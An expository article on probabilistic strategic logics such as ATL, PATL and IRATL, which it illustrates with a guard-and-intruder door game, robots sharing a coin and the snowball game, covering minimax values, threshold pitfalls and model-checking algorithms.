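# Probabilistic strategic logics for multi-agent systems, and their links to game theory and social choice

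## What does a strategic logic say, and why add probability?

Strategic logics are formal languages for stating what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. An agent is any decision-maker in a system, such as a program, a robot, a bidder in an auction, or a person. Temporal logic, which describes change over time, can express that a train never enters a crossing. Strategic logics add a symbol for saying that the gate controller can keep the train out however the train behaves. Computer scientists use them mainly for verification. They write down a model of a system, write the requirement as a formula, and use a program to check whether the formula is true in the model.

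Probabilistic strategic logics do the same for systems in which chance plays a part, because the environment is unreliable or the agents make random choices. *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (Chen, Forejt and colleagues) gives a typical question about a network protocol: can nodes 1 and 2 together make it finish within 45 seconds with probability at least 0.95, whatever nodes 3 and 4 do? Such questions overlap with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and with social choice theory, the study of how votes or bids turn into collective decisions.

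### A guard, an intruder and two doors

A building has a left door and a right door. One night, a guard chooses one door to cover and an intruder chooses one to try, neither knowing the other's choice. A covered door holds. If the intruder tries an uncovered door, the left one gives way with probability 0.8 and the right one, which has a better lock, with probability 0.4. The night ends "in" if the intruder gets in and "safe" otherwise.

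This is a small stochastic game structure, the kind of model that probabilistic strategic logics describe. In the definition of Chen and Lu, in *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic and Model Checking Algorithm*, it consists of a finite set of agents, a finite set of states, the basic facts true in each state, the actions open to each agent there, and a transition function. All agents act at once. Their choices together make up a joint action, and for each state and joint action the transition function gives a probability distribution over the next state. The two-door game has three states, "night", "safe" and "in", and four joint actions in "night":

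| Guard covers | Intruder tries | Next state "safe" | Next state "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1 | 0 |
| left | right | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| right | left | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| right | right | 1 | 0 |

By convention, once the game reaches "safe" or "in", it stays there forever. This makes every play infinitely long (night, safe, safe, and so on), so the logics need no separate treatment of games that stop.

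### Strategies and the probabilities they fix

A strategy is a rule that maps each history, the finite sequence of states so far, to a probability distribution over the agent's available actions. A deterministic strategy always puts probability 1 on one action, while a randomised strategy may spread the probability over several, as when the guard tosses a coin to choose the door.

Strategies also differ in how much of the history they use. Suppose the game returns to "night" after each safe night. A guard who covers the left door with probability 2/3 every night has a memoryless strategy, because the rule depends only on the current state. A guard who alternates between the doors must remember whether the night is odd or even, which takes one bit of memory. A guard with perfect recall can use the whole history, and so can cover the left door on exactly the prime-numbered nights, which is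 impossible with any fixed amount of memory.

As long as one agent's strategy is open, the question "how probable is a break-in?" has no answer. Once every agent has a strategy it has exactly one, because what remains is a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. In the one-night game, let p be the probability that the guard covers the left door and q the probability that the intruder tries it. The intruder gets in with probability

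0.8 · (1 − p) · q + 0.4 · p · (1 − q).

If both toss fair coins, this comes to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. In general, the probability of moving to a given next state is the sum, over all joint actions, of the chance that the strategies produce the joint action times the chance that it leads to that state. When all strategies are memoryless, the chain has only the finitely many states of the game. With perfect recall, its states are the infinitely many histories, which is much of the reason automatic checking is difficult.

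The chain gives a probability to every event that the temporal operators can describe. There are four of them:

- X φ: φ is true in the next state.
- F φ: φ is true at some time.
- G φ: φ is always true.
- φ U ψ: ψ is true at some time, and φ is true at every step until then.

In the many-night game with two coin-tossers, X in ("in on the next night") has probability 0.3, and three safe nights in a row have probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The chance of an unbroken run of safe nights shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, so F in ("eventually in") has probability 1 and G ¬in ("never in") has probability 0.

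### ATL and its all-or-nothing answers

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced the operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, on which the later logics build. In this logic, called ATL, formulas have the form ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, where C is a coalition (any set of agents acting together) and ψ is a goal that uses one temporal operator. The formula is true in a state if the members of C have strategies, one for each member, that together ensure ψ on every play from that state, whatever the opponents (the agents outside C) do.

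A shared-memory example from the same work shows what ATL adds to the earlier temporal logic CTL. CTL can require that processor a can always read a memory cell if all processors cooperate. The ATL formula with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ requires that a can read it no matter what the other processors do. CTL's two quantifiers are the extreme cases of ATL's: ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that some play satisfies ψ when C contains all agents, and that every play does when C is empty.

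ATL's own game structures contain no chance, so each joint action leads to a single next state. The two doors can be modelled by adding a third agent, "lock", which determines whether an uncovered door holds, and leaving it outside the guard's coalition. The formula ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩G¬in means that the guard has a strategy that keeps the intruder out. It is false in "night" because, whichever door the guard covers, there is a play in which the intruder tries the other one and the lock fails. Tossing a coin to choose the door does not help, because such plays remain possible. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* that randomising adds no power anywhere in ATL.

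The other side cannot force its result either. ⟨⟨intruder, lock⟩⟩F in is false because the guard may be standing behind whichever door the intruder tries. Alur and colleagues give a similar one-step game, in which one player cannot enforce a fact and the other cannot avoid it. They also note that in turn-based games, where only one agent has a choice in each state, one side or the other, in contrast, always has a winning strategy.

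Suppose the locks are changed so that an uncovered left door gives way once in a million attempts and an uncovered right door once in a billion. ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩G¬in is still false, since a single bad play refutes it. It is also false if both doors give way every time, and it becomes true only if some door never fails. This strictness suits a requirement such as "two trains never occupy the same track", but in a system with unreliable parts it makes nearly every useful guarantee false.

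Strategy Logic is a version of ATL that names strategies, so one can write "there is a strategy x such that for every strategy y the goal holds when the guard plays x and the intruder plays y". Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced it in 2007 for two players who take turns, and *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extended it to any number of agents acting simultaneously.

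### Guarantees with a number attached

Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such logics as roughly a maximin analysis of two-player zero-sum games with yes-or-no payoffs. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is to an agent, and the expected payoff is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. If the guard gains 100 from a safe night and loses 300 from a break-in, and both players toss coins, the guard's expected payoff is 0.7 · 100 − 0.3 · 300 = −20. A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other side's loss. If the guard gets 1 for "safe" and 0 for "in", and the intruder loses the same amounts, the game is zero-sum and the guard's expected payoff equals the probability of a safe night.

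The maximin is the highest expected payoff that an agent can guarantee. For each of its strategies one finds the opponents' most damaging reply, and then one picks the strategy whose worst case is best:

| Guard's strategy | Safe if intruder tries left | Safe if intruder tries right | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| always left | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| always right | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| fair coin | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
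| left with probability 2/3 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 |

No strategy guarantees a higher probability of safety than the one in the last row. If the guard covers the left door, the weaker one, with probability p, the night is safe with probability 0.2 + 0.8p against an attempt on the left and 1 − 0.4p against an attempt on the right. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is greatest when they are equal, at p = 2/3, where both are 11/15. No higher guarantee is possible, because an intruder who tries the left door with probability only 1/3 gets in with probability 4/15 whichever door the guard covers.

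Probabilistic ATL (PATL) writes such a number into the operator. In this building, ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 G¬in is true and ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.75 G¬in is false, though better locks would change which formulas are true. The guard needs a randomised strategy to guarantee 0.7, because deterministic strategies can guarantee only 0.6. The guarantee would also fall to 0.6 if the intruder could watch the guard take up position, because the game would then be turn-based.

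For a coalition of several agents, it also matters whether they share a source of randomness. Brice and colleagues describe two robots that must push an object through a sliding door, which an adversary opens on the left or on the right at each step. If the robots push in different directions, the object breaks. If they push in the same direction but the opening is on the other side, they try again. With a shared fair coin that the adversary cannot see, they always agree and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so they eventually succeed with probability 1. With a private fair coin each, an attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, breaks the object with probability 1/2 and changes nothing with probability 1/4. They then eventually succeed with probability 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3, and no other pair of independent strategies guarantees more.

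These figures assume that the team commits first and the adversary replies. If the adversary committed first, the robots could reply with an agreed deterministic plan and succeed with probability 1. In the two-door game, which has one agent on each side, the answer is 11/15 whichever side commits first.

The main logics appeared over about two decades. Alur and colleagues presented ATL in 1997 and published the full version in 2002. Chen and Lu added probability thresholds in 2007 to create PATL, and *Stochastic Game Logic*, by Baier, Brázdil and colleagues, proposed a related logic the same year. The 2013 article by Chen and colleagues describes both rPATL, which adds expected rewards such as time or energy used, and software that checks its formulas. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* (2019), by Aminof and colleagues, defines PSL, which has named strategies and can compare the probabilities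 they produce.

### Model checking and what it costs

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a formula is true in a finite model. Kwiatkowska explains in *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* that in probabilistic model checking, the model contains chance and the requirement concerns a quantity, such as the probability of a critical failure or the expected time until a process ends.

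The ATL algorithm works backwards from the goal. To evaluate ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩G¬in, it starts with the states in which ¬in is true, "night" and "safe". It then removes every state in which the guard has no action that keeps the next state inside the set whatever the others do. This removes "night", because the next state can be "in" whichever door the guard chooses, and keeps "safe". A second round removes nothing, so the algorithm stops. The formula is true in "safe" and false in "night".

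Alur and colleagues show that the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the structure and the length of the formula. But the structure itself typically grows exponentially with the length of the system's description. A system of thirty on-off switches, for example, has more than a billion states.

Richer logics require more computation. Researchers measure this with complexity classes, which group problems by how the time or memory an algorithm needs grows with the input.

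| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | Time that grows polynomially with the input is enough |
| NP | Checking a proposed solution takes polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer |
| Δ₂ᵖ | Polynomial time is enough for an algorithm that may also consult a solver for NP problems, each query depending on earlier answers |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory is enough, however long the computation runs |
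| EXPTIME | Exponential time is enough |
| EXPSPACE | Exponential memory is enough |

Each class contains those above it in the table. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. The prefix 2, as in 2EXPTIME, means that the bound is doubly exponential. Undecidable problems are outside all the classes because no algorithm answers them correctly on every input, however much time and memory it has. Jamroga and Penczek caution that the classes describe only the hardest inputs of each size and ignore constant factors, but they still consider the classes a good indication of how well a problem scales.

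Model checking is in P for ATL and 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL*, which allows arbitrary combinations of temporal operators in the goal. Deciding whether a team like the two robots can reach its goal with probability 1 is in P if the members share their randomness, but Brice and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete if they do not.

Memory and information matter even more. In *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments*, Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2023) show that when agents see only part of the state, PATL model checking is Δ₂ᵖ-complete if the coalition uses deterministic memoryless strategies. With perfect recall, the corresponding problem for PATL* is undecidable even for a single agent. PSL model checking needs at most exponential space in the size of the system with memoryless strategies, and is undecidable with perfect recall.

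## How does one write that a coalition can reach a goal with a given probability?

PATL has two kinds of formula. A state formula, such as ¬in, is true or false in a state, and a path formula, such as G¬in, is true or false of a whole play. The operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ makes a state formula out of a path formula by comparing a probability with a threshold. Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies*, write the grammar in two lines, with Φ for state formulas and ψ for path formulas:

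- Φ ::= p | ¬Φ | Φ ∨ Φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩⋈d ψ
- ψ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ R Φ

The sign ::= means "has one of these forms", and the bars separate the forms. The letter p stands for any basic fact, C for any coalition, d for a rational number from 0 to 1, and ⋈ for one of ≤, <, > and ≥. The only new operator is R, "release". Φ₁ R Φ₂ is true of a play if Φ₂ holds at every step up to and including the first at which Φ₁ holds, or forever if Φ₁ never does. The familiar operators F and G are abbreviations. F Φ stands for ⊤ U Φ and G Φ for ⊥ R Φ, where ⊤ is always true and ⊥ is always false.

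PATL* keeps the first line but lets path formulas combine freely: ψ ::= Φ | ¬ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ | ψ R ψ. In PATL, by contrast, every temporal operator needs its own ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ directly in front of it. Take the version of the two-door game that returns to "night" after each safe night. The guard can guarantee one safe night with probability 11/15, and so three in a row with probability (11/15)³, about 0.394. The PATL* formula ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.39 XXX¬in is therefore true. PATL has no XXX, and nesting is no substitute for it. The formula

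⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 X ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 X ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 X ¬in

means that the guard can, with probability at least 0.7, reach a state from which the guard can, with probability at least 0.7, reach another such state, and so on. The probabilities never get multiplied. Ten of these operators in a row still make a true formula, although the guard can guarantee ten safe nights only with probability 0.045.

A forest patrol example in the same 2024 paper needs PATL* for a different reason. Ann guards the two eastern zones and Bob the two western ones. Each can cover one zone at a time, and Carol attacks one zone at a time. The question is whether Ann and Bob can ensure that each keeps at least one zone undestroyed forever. Expressing this puts "zone 1 is never destroyed or zone 2 is never destroyed" under a single strategic operator, which the PATL grammar forbids. Ann and Bob can achieve this goal with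 probability 1, since each can stay in one zone forever.

### The truth condition at the two doors

The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥d ψ is true in a state if C has a strategy that makes the probability of ψ from that state at least d, whatever strategies the other agents use. The other comparison signs work the same way. Chen and Lu describe this as a game in which a protagonist picks strategies for C, an antagonist then picks strategies for everyone else, and the protagonist wins if the resulting probability meets the threshold.

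The formula ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 G¬in is true in "night" if the guard can cover the left door with some probability p that makes the night safe with probability at least 0.7, whatever the intruder does. Only the intruder's two fixed replies need checking, because a randomised reply gives an average of their probabilities of a safe night and so cannot be worse for the guard than both. The probabilities worked out earlier, 0.2 + 0.8p against an attempt on the left and 1 − 0.4p against an attempt on the right, are both at least 0.7 when p lies between 0.625 and 0.75, so the formula is true.

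A guard who may not randomise can choose only p = 0 or p = 1, and both lie outside the range, so the formula is false for that guard. The notation doesn't show whether randomising is allowed, so a reader can interpret the threshold only by also knowing which strategies are permitted. Chen and Lu allow strategies that randomise and use the whole history. The 2023 paper by Belardinelli and colleagues restricts the coalition to memoryless strategies that respect what its members can see, and its main result concerns deterministic ones.

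Chen and Lu also allow the sign "=", which the later papers drop. The formula ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩=r G¬in is true if the guard has a single strategy that keeps the night safe with probability exactly r whatever the intruder does. The two expressions above are equal only at p = 2/3, so the formula is true only for r = 11/15.

### The intruder's side and von Neumann's theorem

The intruder's best strategy is to try the left door with probability 1/3, which makes ⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩≥4/15 F in true. Since 11/15 and 4/15 add up to 1, neither side can guarantee a higher probability.

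With fixed doors, the guard can guarantee safety with probability 0.6, and the intruder cannot guarantee any chance of getting in. ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 G¬in and ⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩>0.3 F in are therefore both false. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this gap between the players' guarantees disappears when they can randomise. In every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions, the highest expected payoff that one player can guarantee then equals the lowest to which the other can limit that player. This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game.

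Everett's theorem is the corresponding result for games that move through many states before they end, as Asadi, Brice and Henzinger (2026) recall in *Beyond Optimality*. Because of this theorem, a goal has a single value for a coalition, no matter who commits to a strategy first.

In general, if an uncovered left door gives way with probability a and an uncovered right door with probability b, the guard should cover the left door with probability a/(a + b), and the intruder then gets in with probability ab/(a + b). If the locks fail once in a million and once in a billion attempts, that probability is just under one in a billion. ATL's ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩G¬in is then false, while PATL's ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.99999999 G¬in is true.

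### What "a strategy for C" means when C is a team

Von Neumann's theorem treats each side as one player. Chen and Lu define a coalition's strategy as one strategy for each member, so the members randomize independently. But their algorithm merges the coalition into a single player who picks joint actions and can therefore correlate the members' choices. For the two robots at the sliding door, the definition gives a value of 1/3, while the algorithm gives 1.

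Brice and colleagues report that later results all seem to assume shared randomness, but that only some of the accompanying definitions do. To resolve this, they propose Individually Randomised ATL (IRATL), which marks every strategic operator as "sh" for shared randomness or "ind" for individual randomness.

The opponents need no such mark, because a shared coin would not help them. They reply to a fixed strategy, and some deterministic reply to it is always as good as any randomised one.

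When players randomize individually, the negation of "the coalition can guarantee this probability" does not imply that its opponents can keep it below that probability. With private coins, the robots cannot guarantee the goal with probability 0.5. But the environment has no strategy that holds them below 0.5, because they succeed with probability 1 whenever it commits to a strategy first.

### Thresholds that point the wrong way

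By the truth condition, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤d ψ means that C has a strategy that keeps the probability of ψ at or below d. It is the easiest formula to misread, because it looks like a limit on C's power over ψ rather than a power that C has. If the intruder could also stay at home, for example, ⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩≤0 F in would be true however dangerous the intruder is.

The 2023 paper by Belardinelli and colleagues contains this mistake. It models a committee that interviews candidates one at a time. A candidate is selected if all voters accept and rejected if all voters reject. A split vote selects the candidate with some fixed probability between 0 and 1. For the candidate now in the room, the paper gives the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤1/4 X selected and explains it as meaning that the probability with which C ensures the selection is at most 1/4.

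The formula is true of the coalition of all voters because they can all reject the candidate, even though their power is the greatest possible, since they can also select the candidate with certainty. It is false of the empty coalition, which has no power at all. The formula would then hold only if the probability stayed at or below 1/4 however everybody voted, and they might all accept. The formula that matches the explanation is ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩>1/4 X selected, which means that no strategy of C guarantees selection with a probability above 1/4. This formula is correctly false of the coalition of all voters and true of the empty coalition.

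The same example uses a second formula, ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥1 F selected, to express that C cannot select a candidate whom the committee has already rejected. The formula is weaker than that. It rules out only a guarantee with probability 1, so it would still be true if C could bring the rejected candidate back with probability 0.99. Replacing "≥1" with ">0" rules out a guarantee with any positive probability. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩≤0 F selected, where ∅ is the empty coalition, expresses that nobody can bring the candidate back.

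The dual operator C can be misread in a similar way. In ATL, Cψ means that C cannot prevent ψ. Belardinelli and colleagues extend this to probabilities by defining C⋈d ψ as ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩⋈d ¬ψ. At the two doors, guard≥0.75 F in stands for ¬⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.75 G¬in, which is true because the guard can guarantee keeping the intruder out with probability at most 11/15. It means that for every strategy of the guard, the intruder has a reply that makes the probability of a break-in greater than 0.25. The 0.75 is the probability with which the guard would have to prevent the break-in, not the probability of the break-in itself. A plainer formula for "C cannot keep the probability of ψ below d" is ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩<d ψ.

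### At least 1, and as near 1 as you like

A value is a limit, and a coalition may be able to approach it without ever attaining it. The standard example is the hide-or-run game, also known as the snowball game, which Kumar and Shiau devised in 1981, according to *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022). A runner hides behind a bush and wants to get home dry. An opponent holds a single snowball. In each round both choose at once:

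| Runner | Thrower | Result |
|---|---|---|
| hides | waits | another round |
| hides | throws | the snowball is gone and the runner gets home |
| runs | waits | the runner gets home |
| runs | throws | the snowball hits the runner |

Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024) work the game out in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*. Let the runner run with a small probability ε in every round. Once this strategy is in place, it is enough to consider throwers who also throw with a constant probability, x. The probability P of getting home then satisfies

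P = ε(1 − x) + (1 − ε)x + (1 − ε)(1 − x)P,

where the last term covers the rounds in which nothing happens. Solving for P gives

P = 1 − xε / (ε + x(1 − ε)).

This is smallest when x = 1, where it equals 1 − ε. Intuitively, the thrower has one shot, and whenever it comes, the runner is in the open with probability only ε. If the shot never comes, the runner eventually runs home. So the runner can guarantee 0.99 with ε = 0.01, and 0.999999 with a smaller ε and a longer expected wait.

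No strategy gets the runner home with probability exactly 1. If the runner never runs, the thrower can wait forever and the runner never gets home. Otherwise, the thrower can wait until the first round in which the runner runs with positive probability and throw then, so the snowball hits with that probability. In PATL, ⟨⟨runner⟩⟩≥d F home is therefore true for every d below 1 and false for d = 1, although the value is 1.

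De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman distinguished three kinds of success in *Concurrent Reachability Games*. A player wins surely if every play reaches the goal, almost surely if one strategy reaches it with probability 1 against all opponents, and limit-surely if for every ε > 0 some strategy reaches it with probability above 1 − ε. The robots with a shared coin win almost surely but not surely, because they could guess wrong forever. The runner wins limit-surely but not almost surely. PATL can express "almost surely" with ≥1, but "limit-surely" would take infinitely many PATL formulas. IRATL has an operator for limit-sure winning. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) proves that model checking the part of IRATL without numerical thresholds is Δ₂ᵖ-complete.

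The last two kinds can differ only when players move simultaneously. If the thrower had to act first and in plain view, the runner would stay hidden when a throw came and run when none did. *A Survey of Stochastic Omega Regular Games* states that almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide in all turn-based stochastic games. Whether a strategy can attain the value also depends on the goal. Kiefer and colleagues prove that an agent with finitely many actions who wants to avoid a bad state always has a memoryless strategy that attains the value. The guard can therefore attain 11/15, so ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥11/15 G¬in is true.

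Asadi and colleagues have the thrower secretly toss a coin at the start and, depending on the result, either never throw or throw with probability 0.5 in every round. Against this strategy, a runner who never runs stays behind the bush forever with probability 1/2, and a runner who does run risks a hit. Either way, the probability of getting home is below 1, but the runner can bring it as close to 1 as desired by hiding for long enough before running. Hence ⟨⟨thrower⟩⟩>0 G¬home is true, while ⟨⟨thrower⟩⟩≥d G¬home is false for every d above 0.

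Four questions about a threshold d therefore have to be kept apart, and Asadi and colleagues remark that the literature has often run them together:

| Question | Runner getting home, d = 1 | Thrower preventing it, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the value greater than d? | no | no |
| Does one strategy always give more than d? (⟨⟨C⟩⟩>d) | no | yes |
| Does one strategy always give at least d? (⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥d) | no | yes |
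| Is the value at least d? | yes | yes |

Chen and Lu's original algorithm replaces both ≥ r and > r by a test of whether the value is greater than r. This can give the wrong answer only when the value equals the threshold. For example, it wrongly makes ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥11/15 G¬in false. With a threshold of 1 the test can never succeed, so the algorithm would reject ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥1 G¬in even in the state "safe", where nothing can go wrong any more. Probability 1 is also one of the first thresholds a designer is likely to write down. It is still an open question whether any algorithm can correctly decide all PATL formulas on games with simultaneous moves, and part of the difficulty is handling thresholds that equal the value.

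Another variant from Asadi and colleagues shows that, at the threshold, both sides can lack a strategy that guarantees their goal. Suppose that a throw at a hiding runner sends the runner home with probability 1/2 instead of for certain. The value for the runner is then 1/2. The runner cannot guarantee 1/2, for the same reason as before. If the runner runs with positive probability in some round, the thrower can throw in that round, and if the runner never runs, the thrower can wait forever. But the thrower cannot guarantee more than 1/2 either. If the thrower throws with probability above 1/2 in every round, the runner can keep hiding and get home with probability 1/2. If the thrower throws with probability 1/2 or less in some round, the runner can hide until that round and then run. So ⟨⟨runner⟩⟩≥1/2 F home and ⟨⟨thrower⟩⟩>1/2 G¬home are both false. In terms of the dual operator, the runner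 cannot prevent G¬home from having probability above 1/2, yet the thrower has no single strategy that enforces it.

### Ability against predicted opponents

All of these formulas assume that the other agents act in the way that is worst for the coalition. Bulling and Jamroga (2009), in *What Agents Can Probably Enforce*, object that this is often unreasonable, because the others may be friendly, indifferent, or too poorly informed to do the most damaging thing. They accept the worst-case assumption for life-critical systems, security protocols and space missions, where failure is unacceptable. Elsewhere they want to measure how well a strategy does against the behaviour one expects.

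Bulling and Jamroga's logic pATL uses a prediction ω, a probability distribution over what the opponents will do. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with superscript p and subscript ω means that coalition A has a strategy that achieves the goal with probability at least p if the opponents behave according to ω. One could instead measure the share of the opponents' possible strategies against which a given strategy succeeds. Bulling and Jamroga point out that this assumes the opponents choose at random with equal probabilities, which is too strong when statistics or learning give a better estimate of what they will do.

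In their example, agents 1 and 2 each choose between two actions. Fact r becomes true if their choices match, and fact s becomes true if they differ. Under the worst-case standard, agent 1 can guarantee either fact with probability 0.5 by tossing a coin. If agent 2 is known to choose one action with probability 0.7, agent 1 can achieve r with probability 0.7 by choosing the same action, or s with probability 0.7 by choosing the other.

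Suppose the records show that intruders try the left door 70% of the time. Covering the left door then keeps the night safe with probability 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.88, and covering the right door with probability 0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 1 = 0.44. The guard should always cover the left door and can claim 0.88, where PATL allows only 11/15. The guard doesn't need to randomise, since some fixed door is always a best reply to a fixed prediction. The guard's best probability falls to 11/15 only if the intruder is predicted to try the left door one time in three. This is the intruder's own best strategy, and against it both doors do equally well.

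A prediction must also specify when the opponents make their random choices. In Bulling and Jamroga's mixed predictions, the opponents draw one complete plan at the start and keep to it, while in their behavioural predictions, the opponents draw again at every visit to a state. Suppose that in the many-night game the intruder is equally likely to try either door and the guard always covers the left. If the intruder draws only once, the building stays safe forever with probability 0.5, because that is the chance that the intruder tries the left door every night. If the intruder draws every night, they eventually try the right door with probability 1, so the building stays safe forever with probability 0.

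The difference between mixed and behavioural predictions also determines whether pATL can express what ATL expresses. With a mixed prediction that gives every plan some positive probability, success with probability 1 is equivalent to ATL's guarantee, because a single bad plan would lower the probability. With behavioural predictions, this equivalence fails in models with loops. If an opponent could block the goal by repeating one action forever, but chooses that action with a probability below 1 each time, the probability of blocking it forever is 0. The coalition then succeeds with probability 1 in pATL, even though it has no guarantee in ATL. Behavioural predictions are easier to check, however, taking time proportional to the size of the model and the formula, whereas checking mixed predictions is NP-hard.

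The weakness of the predicted notion is that it assumes opponents do not react. The guard who always covers the left door does better than 11/15 as long as the intruder tries that door more than one time in three, so the 70% forecast can be quite wrong without doing harm. But an intruder who notices the habit will switch to the right door, and the probability of safety then drops from 0.88 to 0.6, below the 11/15 that the randomising guard can guarantee. Belardinelli and colleagues make the same point about the forest. If Ann and Bob always respond to the same situation by covering the same zones, they leave the same two of the four zones open each time, and an attacker who remembers them can return. If each defender instead tosses a coin to choose between two zones, Carol finds her target covered half the time, however long she has been watching.

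## How is such a claim checked when every agent sees the whole state?

If every agent always sees the current state, checking a PATL formula comes down to computing values. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, give a procedure with four steps:

1. Start with the innermost part of the formula, find the states in which it is true, and work outwards.
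2. At each strategic operator, merge the coalition into one player and all other agents into a second player.
3. Compute the value of the resulting two-player game in every state.
4. Compare the value with the threshold.

The rest of this section mostly uses the two-door game played every night, which has only the states "night" and "in".

In the formula ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 X ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥0.7 X ¬in, step 1 starts with the innermost part, ¬in, which is true only in "night". The inner operator is also true only there, because the guard can stay in "night" for one more step with probability 11/15. The algorithm then treats {night} like a basic fact and evaluates the outer operator in the same way. It keeps only whether the inner formula holds in each state, not the probability 11/15, so nested thresholds never multiply.

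In step 2, each joint action of the coalition contains one action per member, so three agents with four actions each become a single player with 64 actions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define truth on this merged game, so their definition agrees with their algorithm, unlike Chen and Lu's. However, their definition and algorithm then both apply to a team with a shared coin. Brice and colleagues have written a separate implementation for teams without one, such as the robots at the sliding door.

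### One night as a linear program

In a single round, the two players face a table of probabilities, called a matrix game. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, finds its value. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities with which the guard covers the left and the right door. The program is to maximise v subject to

- x₁ + 0.2x₂ ≥ v (the intruder tries the left door),
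- 0.6x₁ + x₂ ≥ v (the intruder tries the right door),
- x₁ + x₂ = 1, with x₁ and x₂ at least 0.

The solution is v = 11/15 with x₁ = 2/3, which gives both the value and the guard's strategy. A table of any size can be solved the same way, with one variable for each action of the coalition and one constraint for each action of the opponents. A corresponding program for the intruder minimises v over the intruder's probabilities and gives the same value, along with the intruder's best strategy. Both programs can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of agents.

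### Many nights by value iteration

Value iteration extends this to longer games by working backwards. Let vₙ be the guard's value for n safe nights in a row, with v₀ = 1. If the guard and the intruder choose the same door, the guard gets through the night with n − 1 nights left, so the entry in the table is vₙ₋₁. If the guard covers the left door and the intruder tries the right one, the guard gets through the night only with probability 0.6, so the entry is 0.6vₙ₋₁. Every entry in the one-night table is multiplied by vₙ₋₁ in this way, so vₙ = (11/15)vₙ₋₁.

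| Nights | Guard's value for no break-in | Intruder's value for a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 11/15 ≈ 0.733 | 4/15 ≈ 0.267 |
| 2 | 121/225 ≈ 0.538 | 104/225 ≈ 0.462 |
| 3 | 1331/3375 ≈ 0.394 | 2044/3375 ≈ 0.606 |
| 10 | ≈ 0.045 | ≈ 0.955 |

The guard's value tends to 0, so ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩≥d G¬in is false in this game for every positive d. This means the guard cannot guarantee any positive probability of keeping the house safe forever.

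In a larger game, the algorithm solves one matrix game for each state in each round. To evaluate φ₁ U φ₂, it gives the value 1 to states where φ₂ is true and 0 to states where neither φ₁ nor φ₂ is. In every other state, the matrix entry for a pair of actions is the average of the next states' values from the previous round, weighted by the probability of reaching each state. The same algorithm handles G φ, because keeping φ true with probability at least d is the same as keeping the probability of F ¬φ at or below 1 − d. The third column of the table shows the calculation for F ¬φ.

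If the formula limits the number of steps, the algorithm computes the exact value in that many rounds. Without a limit, the values only converge towards it.

Step 4 also needs care when there is no limit. Kwiatkowska and colleagues make ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥d ψ true whenever the value is at least d, even if no strategy attains it. In the hide-or-run game, their test therefore makes ⟨⟨runner⟩⟩≥1 F home true, the opposite mistake to Chen and Lu's. If a computed value is very close to the threshold, it is safest to treat the answer as undecided.

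### Why taking turns makes it easier

If the intruder watches the guard take up position each night, the game is turn-based and the algorithm needs no linear programs. It takes the largest available value at states where the coalition moves and the smallest at states where the opponents move. The guard's value is then 0.6 for one night and 0.216 for three.

Parker compares the two versions of value iteration in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*. In the turn-based version, both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and memoryless, and there are only finitely many such strategies.

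Such strategies also serve as short proofs. If the value is at least d, an optimal strategy for the coalition proves it, because once that strategy is fixed, only the opponents have choices left, and their best reply can be found in polynomial time. If the value is below d, an optimal strategy for the opponents proves it in the same way. Deciding whether the value is at least d is therefore in NP ∩ co-NP, where co-NP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time.

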